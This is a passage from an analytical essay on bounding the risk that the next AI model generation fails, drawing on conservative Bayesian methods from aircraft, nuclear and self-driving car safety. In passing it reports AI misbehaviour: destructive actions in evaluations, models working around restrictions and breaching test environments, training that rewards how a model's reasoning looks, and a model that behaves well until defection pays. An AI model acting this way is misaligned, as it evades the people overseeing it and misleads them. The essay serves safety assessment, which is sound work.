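An assessor can't use the record to choose between values of r or to infer a trend, because the result depends on which model the prior describes. Under a uniform prior on the next model's failure probability, 12 clean generations are about 13 times as probable with r = 1.2 as with r = 0.8, because a rising hazard implies that the earlier models were very safe. Under a uniform prior on the first model's failure probability, they are about seven times as probable with r = 0.8 as with r = 1.2, because a falling hazard implies that the later models were very safe.

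The positions of failures in a record provide some evidence of a trend. Of the 22 Claude releases up to the July 2026 disclosure, the 14th, 17th and 20th failed. If the odds of failure change by a constant factor at each release, the factor that best fits those positions is about 1.2. But that factor makes the pattern only four times as probable as no trend does, and the usual 95% range runs from about 0.97 to 1.7. Across that range, the bound after 12 clean generations runs from 18% to 88%. The factor also includes the effect of heavier testing.

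#### Discounting the older generations

An assessor who suspects drift without knowing its direction might give older generations less weight. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) works out how this weighting affects conformal prediction, a method that uses past results to make predictions that hold at least a stated share of the time. For yes/no trials, the guarantee means that if 13 generations are exchangeable, the chance that the first 12 are clean and the thirteenth fails is at most 1/13, or 7.7%, because a single failure is equally likely to be in any of the 13 places.

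The method can give the generation k steps back a weight of ρᵏ, with ρ below 1. The limit is then 1 divided by one plus the sum of the weights. With ρ = 0.8, the weights of 12 generations add up to 3.7 and the limit rises to 21%. In return, the method is less exposed to drift. If the generations aren't exchangeable, Barber and colleagues add a penalty to the limit, equal to the weighted sum of how much each past generation differs from the one being predicted. For independent yes/no trials, each difference is at most twice the gap in failure probability.

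Suppose the failure probability rises by one percentage point per generation. Without discounting, the limit is 7.7% plus a penalty of 12%, or about 20%. Discounting with ρ = 0.8 gives 21% plus 6.5%, or about 28%. The limit is higher because, with only 12 generations, the lost evidence outweighs the smaller penalty. Discounting lowers the limit only when the failure probability moves by more than about 2.4 points per generation. At five points per generation, it lowers the limit from 68% to 54%, which is still too high to be of much use.

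*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests choosing either a rolling window of recent data or a smooth decay, depending on what is known about the speed of the drift, and notes that the weights determine an effective sample size. However, if the assessor replaces n in the exact bound with the total weight, discounting amounts to assuming that the hazard rises over time. Weights of 0.8ᵏ equal r⁻ᵏ with r = 1.25, so they give the bound for a hazard that rises by a quarter at each release, even if the developer is improving.

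#### Evidence from tests

Developers run many of the same tests on successive models, so the change in a test result could serve as a guide to r, but the evidence so far is mixed. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an online summary of the system card for Mythos Preview, reports that the rate of destructive actions in one evaluation fell from 25.0% for Opus 4.5 to 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview, with the last step a factor of about 0.1. *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, a reader's notes on the same document, includes a test on which the rate of bad behaviour rose from 3% for Opus 4.6 to 7% for Mythos Preview, a factor of about 2.3. Depending on the test, an assessor could therefore conclude that the hazard fell sharply between these two models or that it more than doubled.

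The trend also hasn't been steady. In its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic placed Mythos 5 roughly level with Opus 4.8 and slightly behind Mythos Preview in tests of its behaviour, but ahead of all other earlier Claude models. Yet Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an outside benchmark for prompt injection (attacks that hide instructions in material the model reads). A single factor r can't describe a developer whose models improve in some respects and get worse in others.

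Test results also measure behaviour per run, but a generation's hazard depends on how many runs there are and what the model can do in each. Anthropic reported that people used Mythos Preview more autonomously than any earlier model, and that its skill in software and cybersecurity made it better at working around restrictions. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* repeats the system card's comparison to an experienced mountain guide, whom clients hire to lead them to more dangerous places. If a new model misbehaves half as often per task but people give it three times as many tasks in which it could do harm, r is 1.5 and the bound after 12 clean generations is 78%. To estimate r, an assessor would need figures for both behaviour and exposure, and developers seldom publish exposure figures.

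### A sudden break

The next model might also differ from its predecessors in a way that no trend would predict. Let q be the chance that it lies outside the class of the earlier models, and f its chance of failing if it does. With Laplace's rule for the other case, the estimate is

(1 − q)/(n + 2) + qf

For n = 12, q = 10% and f = 50%, the estimate is 6.4% + 5% = 11.4%. It falls to 6.7% after 50 clean generations and to 5.1% after 1,000, but it can never go below 5%.

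Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply the same formula to scientific reports about catastrophic risks. If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure assumes its argument is sound. If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and a catastrophe would then have a one in a thousand chance of happening, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. The chance of a flaw is not negligible. Ord and colleagues cite a study that found errors in roughly 11% of statistical results in a sample of papers from two leading journals.

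They consider the objection that a flawed argument could just as well have overstated the risk. They reply that when the reported probability is extremely low, almost any alternative is higher. This works for one in a billion but less well for 7.1%, because a model outside the class could easily be safer than its predecessors, for example if the developer has found a better way to train it. If f were 2%, a 10% chance of a break would lower the estimate slightly, to 6.6%. An assessor who adds a term for a break should therefore have some reason to think the break would raise the risk, such as a large gain in ability.

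The break raises the bound more than it raises the estimate. Suppose that, outside the class, every failure probability is equally likely, which gives the same average of 50%. Under a uniform prior and with q = 10%, the 95% credible bound on the next model's failure probability rises from 20.6% to about 50%. It stays there however long the clean record grows, because a 95% bound can leave out only 5% of the probability and so must cover half of the 10% that lies outside the class.

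An independent second argument can reduce the part of the risk that the record doesn't address. Suppose the developer also audits the new model, and the audit has an 80% chance of catching whatever would have made a model outside the class fail. The qf term then falls from 5% to 1%, and the estimate from 11.4% to 7.4%. No number of further clean generations could reduce the qf term. The audit reduces it by less if the same blind spots affect both the audit and the judgement that the models are alike.

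#### What to use for q and f

We could estimate q from the history of earlier jumps, but nobody has kept a consistent list of them. Of four models that Anthropic's 2026 risk reports compared with earlier ones, only Mythos Preview counted as a capability jump. The others were Opus 4.6, Model 2 and another internal model, Model 1, which thezvi reports is broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. Laplace's rule applied to one jump in four steps gives q = 1/3. If no other step between the 29 named releases was a jump, the rule gives q = 1/15 from one jump in 28 steps. With f at 50%, the estimate for the next model after 12 clean generations is 21.4% if q is 1/3 and 10.0% if q is 1/15.

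There is even less evidence about f. Mythos Preview, the only model to follow an acknowledged jump, has no known breach. One clean trial gives an estimate of 1/3 and a bound of 95%. A developer could improve on this by stating publicly, for every release, whether it considers the step a jump and by what measure, but the list would take years to become long enough to be useful.

### Shared causes

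Twelve releases may amount to fewer than twelve independent trials. If they come from three base models, and any failure would come from a flaw in the base that shows up in every release built on it, the record contains only three trials. Laplace's estimate of the probability that a model on a new base will fail is then 20%, and the exact bound is 63%.

Most failures would presumably come partly from the base and partly from what the developer does afterwards. Suppose the base accounts for a share s of each release's total hazard h. The record then contains three independent draws of the base's hazard and 12 of the rest, so its total hazard is 3sh + 12(1 − s)h, and the effective number of generations is 12 − 9s. If s is one half, the effective number is 7.5, the bound is 33% and the estimate is 10.5%.

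All this applies when the next model has a new base. If the developer reuses a base that has supported four clean releases, and any flaw in it would certainly have appeared in them, the assessor can disregard the base's share of the hazard. The same record may therefore support a fairly reassuring forecast for an update and a poor one for the first release on a new base. Developers could settle whether a base is new more easily than they could settle the other questions, by naming the base of each release.

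Counting base models may still overstate the number of independent trials, because a developer's working methods carry over from one base model to the next. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought (models' written reasoning) to the reward function, which scores models in training. A model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to write reasoning that scores well, which makes the reasoning less useful as a warning. The error went unnoticed for a long time and affected Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. These models were closer to one trial than to three for this cause, whether or not they share a base model.

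Shared causes also reduce the number of independent failures. Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 both committed their breaches in the same partner's misconfigured test environments, so an assessor could reasonably count the two as one failure. Such grouping raises the bound more than the estimate. Three failures in 30 independent generations give an estimate of 12.5% and a bound of 23.9%. If the generations came in groups of three that shared an outcome, the same record would amount to one failure in ten trials, with an estimate of 16.7% and a bound of 39.4%.

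### A million conversations with one model

Developers often have far more evidence about a single model than about their models as a group. If a model has had a million conversations without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound on its failure rate of about three per million conversations. But those conversations share one set of trained parameters and one training process, so the model still counts as one generation.

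Even for this one model, the failure rate alone doesn't determine the probability of a failure in deployment, which also depends on how much people use the model. If the deployment is t times as large as the test, the upper bound on the chance of at least one failure after a clean test is 1 − 0.05ᵗ. This is 3% for a deployment a hundredth the size of the test, 95% for one of the same size, and nearly 100% for one ten times the size. Tests are usually much smaller than deployments, so simple counting gives a developer little reassurance.

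*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) offers a better way to extrapolate than counting failures. It uses each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the query produces the behaviour in question. The largest of these probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries, so a developer can estimate how large they will be among many more queries than it has tested. The forecasts were correct for behaviours such as help with dangerous chemical synthesis, over up to a thousand times as many queries. For a model the developer already has, this could replace a "clean" result with a usable failure probability. It doesn't forecast the next model, which may respond to the same queries quite differently.

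Large tests help with the record as a whole if the developer runs them on every generation. Suppose all 12 generations had a million clean conversations each. A model with a failure rate above three in a million would have had less than a 5% chance of passing. If x is the share of the developer's generations with a rate that high, the chance that all 12 pass is at most (1 − 0.95x)^12, which falls to 5% at x = 23.3%. The assessor can now say much more precisely what a good generation is like, but must still allow that up to 23% of generations are not good, and only further generations can lower that figure. Pooling the conversations to claim a failure rate of at most one in four million for the next model would be wrong, because it assumes that the generations are identical.

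### Several differences at once

The table sets out what each kind of difference does to the same record of 12 clean generations.

| Difference | What changes in the calculation | Example | Estimate | 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | All 12 alike | 7.1% | 22.1% |
| Random variation | The figures apply to the average | Any spread | 7.1% | 22.1% |
| Trend | N = r⁻¹ + … + r⁻ⁿ replaces n | r = 1.2 | 15.5% | 49.1% |
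| Break | Estimate becomes (1 − q)/(n + 2) + qf | q = 10%, f = 50% | 11.4% | about 50% |
| Shared causes | The number of independent groups replaces n | Three base models | 20% | 63.2% |

Real records probably combine several of these differences. Suppose the 12 releases come from three base models with four releases each, all of the hazard lies in the base, and it grows by a factor of 1.2 per release, or 2.07 per base. The effective number is then 0.83, which gives an estimate of 35% and a bound of 97%. The uniform prior alone gives an estimate of 50%, so the 12 clean releases have lowered it by only 15 percentage points.

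But stacking pessimistic assumptions is no more objective than ignoring them. If the hazard instead falls by a fifth at each release, the same three bases have an effective number of 23 and a bound of 12%, lower than the original 22.1%. The direction of the trend therefore matters more than whether the count is 12 releases or three bases. Developers could measure the trend better than anyone has so far by rerunning the same tests on every past model that still exists and publishing the results alongside each model's usage.

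## Carrying evidence over to a changed system: methods from software and vehicle safety

Engineers who certify software for aircraft, nuclear plants and self-driving cars often have to judge a new version by the record of an old one. For example, version A may have run without a failure, and a modified version B is ready to go into service. The engineers have methods for working out how much A's record should raise confidence in B, given how far the assessor trusts the change.

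These methods grew out of doubts about whether testing could establish very low failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that their work was a response to a 1990 requirement that some safety-critical systems fail with a probability below 10⁻⁹ per hour. By the rule of three, showing this takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) observed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that such requirements are often near or beyond the limit of the state of the art. Butler and Finelli (1993) concluded in *The infeasibility of quantifying the reliability of life-critical real-time software* that statistical methods can't establish such low rates, even for software designed to tolerate faults. Anyone who claims a very low failure rate therefore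 needs other evidence, such as how the developers designed and checked the system, and a way to combine it with the test results without overstating its strength.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

A Bayesian can put the other evidence into a prior, but few assessors can justify a complete distribution over the failure probability p. They can more easily defend a single statement, such as 90% confidence that p is at most 1%. Infinitely many priors are consistent with that statement. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, finds the prior that gives the least confidence in the claim at issue, and the assessor reports that confidence.

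Suppose the claim is that p is at most 10%, and the record is 12 clean generations. The worst prior places the assessor's 90% and the remaining 10% at the values of p that most reduce confidence in the claim.

The 90% can go anywhere from 0 to 1%. We put it all at 1%, because a clean record is least probable there and so gives this part of the prior the least support. The other 10% can go anywhere above 1%. We put it just above 10%, where the claim is false but a clean record is still as probable as a false claim allows. Twelve clean generations have a probability of 0.99¹², or 88.6%, in the first case and 0.9¹², or 28.2%, in the second. The confidence that p is at most 10% is then

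0.9 × 0.886 / (0.9 × 0.886 + 0.1 × 0.282) = 0.798 / 0.826 = 96.6%

Every other prior that fits the assessor's statement gives at least this much.

Most of the 96.6% confidence came from the assessor's starting belief, which was 90% confidence that p was at most 1%, and therefore at most 10%. The 12 generations multiplied the odds by 3.1 (0.886 divided by 0.282) and cut the doubt from 10% to 3.4%. The same record raises an assessor's confidence from 50% to 76%, or from 10% to 26%.

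The prior belief also replaces much of the testing. This assessor needs only 8 clean generations to be 95% confident that p is at most 10%, while the exact bound requires 29. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, found a similar ratio for self-driving cars. They calculated how many miles without a death would show that a car was at least as safe as American drivers in 2013, whose fatality rate was about 1.09 per hundred million miles. The classical calculation, used in an earlier RAND Corporation study, gives 275 million. An assessor who is 90% sure beforehand that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million, and one who is only 10% sure needs 476 million.

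With this method, no amount of testing can support a claim stricter than the assessor's starting belief. An assessor who says only that p has a 90% chance of being at most 1% can never show that it is at most 0.5%, because the worst prior consistent with that belief puts the whole 90% at exactly 1%.

#### After a failure

If one of the 12 generations fails, the worst prior puts its 90% at the lowest value that the assessor considers possible instead of at 1%, because a failure is least probable there. If that value is zero, confidence in the claim drops to zero and no later clean run can restore it. If the assessor is certain that no developer's failure probability is below 0.1%, confidence drops to 22%, and getting back to 95% takes 53 generations in all, compared with 46 for the exact bound. The method requires less evidence than the exact bound when the record is clean and more when it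 includes a failure. Zhao and colleagues report the same reversal for cars. In an example with 43 deaths, the classical calculation requires about 5 billion miles and theirs requires 79 billion.

This is harsh, but it suits a developer who has claimed that failures are almost impossible, because even one failure is strong evidence against that claim.

The kind of failure matters too. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that can either raise a false alarm or miss a danger. The assessors start out 90% sure that the monitor errs at most 1.09 times in ten billion classifications. As long as the record shows no errors, they all need the same number of classifications to reach 95% confidence, whether or not their logs distinguish the two kinds of error.

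The results differ after one error. If an assessor knows which kind of error occurred but has set a minimum only for the total error rate, a good monitor might have been incapable of that error, so confidence falls to zero permanently. Setting a minimum rate of 10⁻¹⁵ for each kind of error makes recovery possible. But if the error came after 900 billion clean classifications, recovery takes about ten trillion more, a thousand times the number an assessor would calculate from logs that don't distinguish between kinds of error. Salako and Muhammad conclude that an assessor can use a conservative method on coarse data and still reach a dangerously optimistic answer. When the kind of failure is unknown, they recommend calculating the confidence for each possible kind and using the lowest.

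A list that marks each model generation only as "failed" or "clean" is coarse data because it doesn't record the kind of failure. Counting all kinds of failure together does no harm while the record is clean. Once something fails, the assessor should ask how unlikely that particular failure was supposed to be. If the developer had expected occasional data leaks but no breaches, a breach should reduce confidence more than a leak would.

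#### Worst-case forecasts

The worst prior also depends on the question. Zhao and colleagues warn that a prior chosen as the worst case for one quantity gives over-optimistic results when an assessor uses it for another. For a forecast of the next 12 generations in the running example, the worst prior puts the doubtful 10% at a failure probability of about 6.8%, which is high enough to produce failures in the next 12 but low enough for the first 12 to have passed without one. The worst-case chance of at least one failure is then 13.7%. This is much lower than the 48% from Laplace's rule, only because the assessor started out 90% sure that p was at most 1%. The worst-case chance rises to 27% if the assessor starts out 50% sure, and to 57% if 10% sure.

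Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, measured how much a complete prior adds to what an assessor believes. With a uniform prior, software needs 4,602 failure-free runs to have a 99% chance of completing the next 46 without failure. They then divided the possible failure probabilities into three ranges, gave each range the same probability as the uniform prior does, and left open how the probability was spread within it. In the worst case, the same forecast required between 39,000 and 47,000 failure-free runs, and two other forecasts that the uniform prior supports after 4,602 runs required up to 52,000. The smooth shape of the uniform prior, which nobody had justified, had therefore replaced about nine-tenths of the runs needed in the worst case.

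A common practice after a failure is to fix the fault and start the count again. Bev Littlewood and David Wright showed in 1997 that it is more cautious to keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume that the fix changed nothing. Suppose a developer wants the estimated failure probability of 1/14 that Laplace's rule gives after 12 clean generations, but the fifth generation fails. The developer then needs 12 more clean generations if it restarts the count, or 21 if it keeps the whole record.

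### The no-worse-than assumption

Developers who change a system often argue that the new version, B, is at least as safe as the old one, A. Zhao and colleagues express this argument as a probability, φ, the assessor's confidence that B fails no more often than A. They say that a move to a new city or "a thoroughly retrained ML component" calls for this treatment.

If φ is 100%, A's clean trials count fully as evidence about B. At lower values the worst prior has three parts. Suppose a developer has 12 clean generations from its old way of building models (A) and is about to release the first from a new way (B). The assessor is 90% sure that A's failure probability is at most 1%, 80% sure that B is no worse, and wants to know whether B's is at most 10%. The worst case is as follows:

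- With probability 20%, A never fails and B's failure probability is just above 10%.
- With probability 10%, both are just above 10%.
- With probability 70%, both are exactly 1%.

The probability of twelve clean generations from A is 100%, 28.2% and 88.6% in these cases. The weights become 0.200, 0.028 and 0.620, so the confidence in B rises from 70% to 0.620/0.848, or 73.1%.

| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Confidence in B before any record | After 12 clean generations from A | Further clean generations from B needed for 95% |
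|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 96.6% | 0 |
| 99% | 89% | 95.4% | 0 |
| 95% | 85% | 90.6% | 8 |
| 90% | 80% | 84.7% | 13 |
| 80% | 70% | 73.1% | 21 |

#### The paradox

An assessor who starts with A alone needs 8 clean generations to reach 95%. If the assessor is 80% confident that B is no worse than A, B needs 21, even though A already has 12. Zhao and colleagues found the same effect with cars. Version A reached the required confidence after 69 million miles without a death. Version B then needed another 19 million miles if the assessor was 99% sure it was no worse, but 170 million, more than twice as many as A, if the assessor was 80% sure.

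The assessor began with 90% confidence that A met its engineering target. That confidence carries over to B only if B is no worse than A, and in the worst case the 20% doubt about the change adds to the 10% doubt about A. A's record can reduce the doubt about A but not the doubt about the change, because a perfect A followed by a bad B would have produced the same record.

Too many clean trials from A can lower confidence in B. In the example, confidence in B peaks at 73.2% after 15 clean generations from A and falls to 56% after 100. A version A that fails 1% of the time would probably have failed at least once in 100 generations, so the clean record makes it more likely that A never fails, and under the worst prior B is bad in that case. The fall is partly an artefact of looking only at the worst prior, since few people would trust B less because A had done well. But the limit on confidence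 still applies to anyone who can say only that B is probably no worse than A.

Zhao and colleagues give two reasons not to ignore A and assess B from scratch. Discarding knowledge may be unwise, and A's assessment rested on a belief the assessor doesn't hold about B. The practical solution is to find direct evidence about B. An assessor who could justify 90% confidence in B's design would need only 8 clean generations from B, as was the case for A.

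#### Reuse after a change of surroundings

In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026), the assessor has a direct belief about each version as well as the no-worse-than belief. In the paper's example, a self-driving car has driven through a winter and must now drive through a summer in the same city. The assessor is 80% sure, for each season, that the car fails in at most one driving scenario in 10,000, and wants confidence that in summer it fails in at most one in 1,000. Adverse scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so the assessor is 90% sure that the car's failure rate is no higher in summer.

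After 200 clean summer scenarios, they report 84.4% confidence without the winter record and 89.9% with 1,000 clean winter scenarios. They estimate that 1,000 winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones.

The paper's two confidence figures look too high. A guaranteed minimum can't exceed the result from any prior that meets the conditions, and the paper omits its proof. With no winter record, the stated beliefs allow a prior that puts 80% probability on a failure rate of one in 10,000 and 20% on a rate just above one in 1,000, which gives 82.7%. With the winter record, another permitted prior gives 84.7%. On these figures, the winter record adds at most two percentage points, equivalent to at most about 160 summer scenarios. The exchange rate between winter and summer evidence is therefore about as poor as the paper's.

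The old record can raise the guaranteed confidence in B only if the assessor's confidence that B is no worse than A exceeds their confidence that B meets its target. Suppose, in the example with generations, that the assessor is 90% sure that B's failure probability is at most 1% but only 80% sure that B is no worse than A. Adding A's 12 clean generations lowers the guaranteed confidence in B from 90% to 87.6%, so the assessor is better off leaving them out.

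### Doubting that the trials are independent

These calculations assume that trials are independent once p is fixed. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, ask what happens if an assessor is only nearly sure of this. Their model has two parameters, the chance that any given test fails and the chance that a test fails if the previous one did. The tests are independent if the two are equal. If a failure is always followed by another failure, every test repeats the first outcome, so a million tests without a failure give no more evidence than one.

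Their example uses the target of at most one failure in 10,000 demands for the safety protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. Three hypothetical assessors are between 60% and 83% sure beforehand that a system meets it. Each sees a 5% chance that tests tend to repeat the previous outcome and a 5% chance that they tend to alternate. If the tests were independent, confidence would climb towards certainty as failure-free results accumulated. Under the worst prior consistent with the assessors' doubts, confidence follows the same path at first, then lags behind, peaks, and falls towards zero. The fall comes entirely from the possibility that tests repeat, as the possibility that they alternate made no visible difference.

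The same thing happens with 12 clean generations. If the assessor in the running example allows a 5% chance that the generations either all succeed or all fail, the worst-case confidence that p is at most 10% drops from 96.6% to 93.1%. It peaks at 93.5% after 22 clean generations, so it never reaches 95%, and it falls to 88% by 100. It falls because a long clean record is more likely when the generations share an outcome. The chance of 100 clean generations in a row is 37% for a developer with an independent 1% failure probability per generation, but 90% for one whose generations either all succeed or all fail, with a 10% chance of failure.

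The fall to zero depends on the worst prior assigning even good systems a fixed failure rate. In preliminary results from Salako and Zhao, the two paths agree much better when the prior puts some weight on a failure probability of exactly zero. That weight is hard to defend for AI models, but it is easy to imagine releases from one base model turning out good or bad together.

A longer study, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), found that an assessor who starts with too little confidence shouldn't bother testing, because good results will eventually lower that confidence. It also found cases where a system with some failures deserves more confidence than one with none, presumably because isolated failures among clean results show that the tests don't all pass or fail together. Anthropic's three known breaches, with clean releases in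 between, are evidence of this kind, though they also count as failures.

### Staged deployment

An assessor who can't establish enough confidence before release can gather more evidence after it. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, write that traditional safety engineering expects the first unit on the road to be safe enough for mass production. They doubt that anyone can show this for a car that relies on machine learning. They propose that developers instead show that the expected level of safety is acceptable, admit that the true level may be worse, and use feedback after deployment to reduce the uncertainty quickly.

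In 2022 Bishop and two colleagues combined this idea with conservative Bayesian inference and called the result confidence bootstrapping. The developer releases a few vehicles, calculates the worst-case chance of a failure over the next stretch of driving, and enlarges the fleet as miles without a failure lower that chance.

Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a model can't fail in a certain way, and has no opinion about how often it would fail that way if it can. If there has been no such failure so far, the worst-case chance of one during a stage that doubles the model's total use is 2.6%, however much use it has already had. For a stage that multiplies total use by ten, the chance is 7%. If the assessor is only 50% sure, the figures are 17% and 40%. Smaller steps lower the risk at each stage and give the developer a chance to stop before many people are using the model.

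Developers already do something similar, as when Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to a restricted group of organisations. But the breaches of 2026 happened before release, so the stages would have to begin with testing. Staging also works only for failures that someone notices and that people can tolerate once, and it wouldn't catch a model that behaves well until it has a lot to gain from behaving badly.

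Staging produces evidence only about the model in service, but it limits the damage if the belief that the successor is no worse turns out to be wrong.

### What carries over to AI models

The most useful thing to borrow from these methods is the form of the argument. A regulator who asks a developer to justify a low failure probability now gets either a general assurance or, at best, a complete prior whose shape depends on unstated assumptions. Under conservative Bayesian inference, the developer has to defend only two or three numbers, and anyone can recalculate the result with different ones. The assessor also has to state doubt about the change separately from doubt about the old models.

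The starting belief is much harder to transfer. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on the fraction of similar systems, checked in similar ways, that proved safe in long service. For cars, it can also come from simple safety subsystems that use no machine learning, such as one that stops the car, because engineers can verify these by conventional means. Nobody has a comparable population of AI models with long service records. The nearest thing to a simple subsystem is the containment around a model, such as the physical absence of a network connection. An assessor could justifiably be 90% sure of that, and this belief would carry over to a new model better than a belief about the model's goals would. It would still need revising, because a more capable model may find ways out that earlier ones never tried.

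The car studies also cover only one change, made after tens of millions of miles, while every new generation of an AI model is a change. If an assessor is 95% sure at each release that the new model is no worse than the previous one, the 5% doubts over 12 releases can add up to 60%, leaving in the worst case only 40% confidence that the final model is no worse than the first.

The no-worse-than assumption is reasonable for a bug fix, or for a car that moves from winter to summer, but it may be false for a more capable model. With a new generation of models, the system and its surroundings usually both change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues hold the car's software fixed and leave software updates to future work. Salako and Muhammad's data-fidelity results apply only between significant updates, unless someone extends them. If the hazard rises by a fifth at each release, as in one row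 of the earlier trend table, φ should be close to zero.

A falling rate of minor misbehaviour isn't enough to show that a system is safe either. Self-driving car companies publish how often a human driver has to take over, and Zhao and colleagues consider the trend in that figure useful for planning but not a basis for safety claims.

The methods work best if the assessor counts test runs instead of generations. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the old model breaks out of its test environment in at most one run in a million, and wants 95% confidence that the rate is at most one in 100,000. The assessor then needs about 83,000 clean runs from the old model, or about 219,000 from the new one, given 80% confidence that the new model is no worse. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in July 2026, so a large developer could manage these numbers, and side-by-side tests of the two models would give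 some support for φ. The results would cover only behaviour in tests, and the runs would have to be varied enough that they don't all succeed or fail together.

No developer or evaluator seems to have published a conservative Bayesian calculation for successive model generations, although one may exist internally. The closest published work appears to be *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), which uses a related technique that also works with sets of priors. Anthropic's continuity argument already includes a no-worse-than belief, but the company expresses it in words rather than as a probability. If Anthropic set φ at 95% and were 90% confident that its earlier methods had a failure probability of at most 1%, then by the table above, 12 clean generations would give 90.6% confidence that the new model's failure probability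 is at most 10%.
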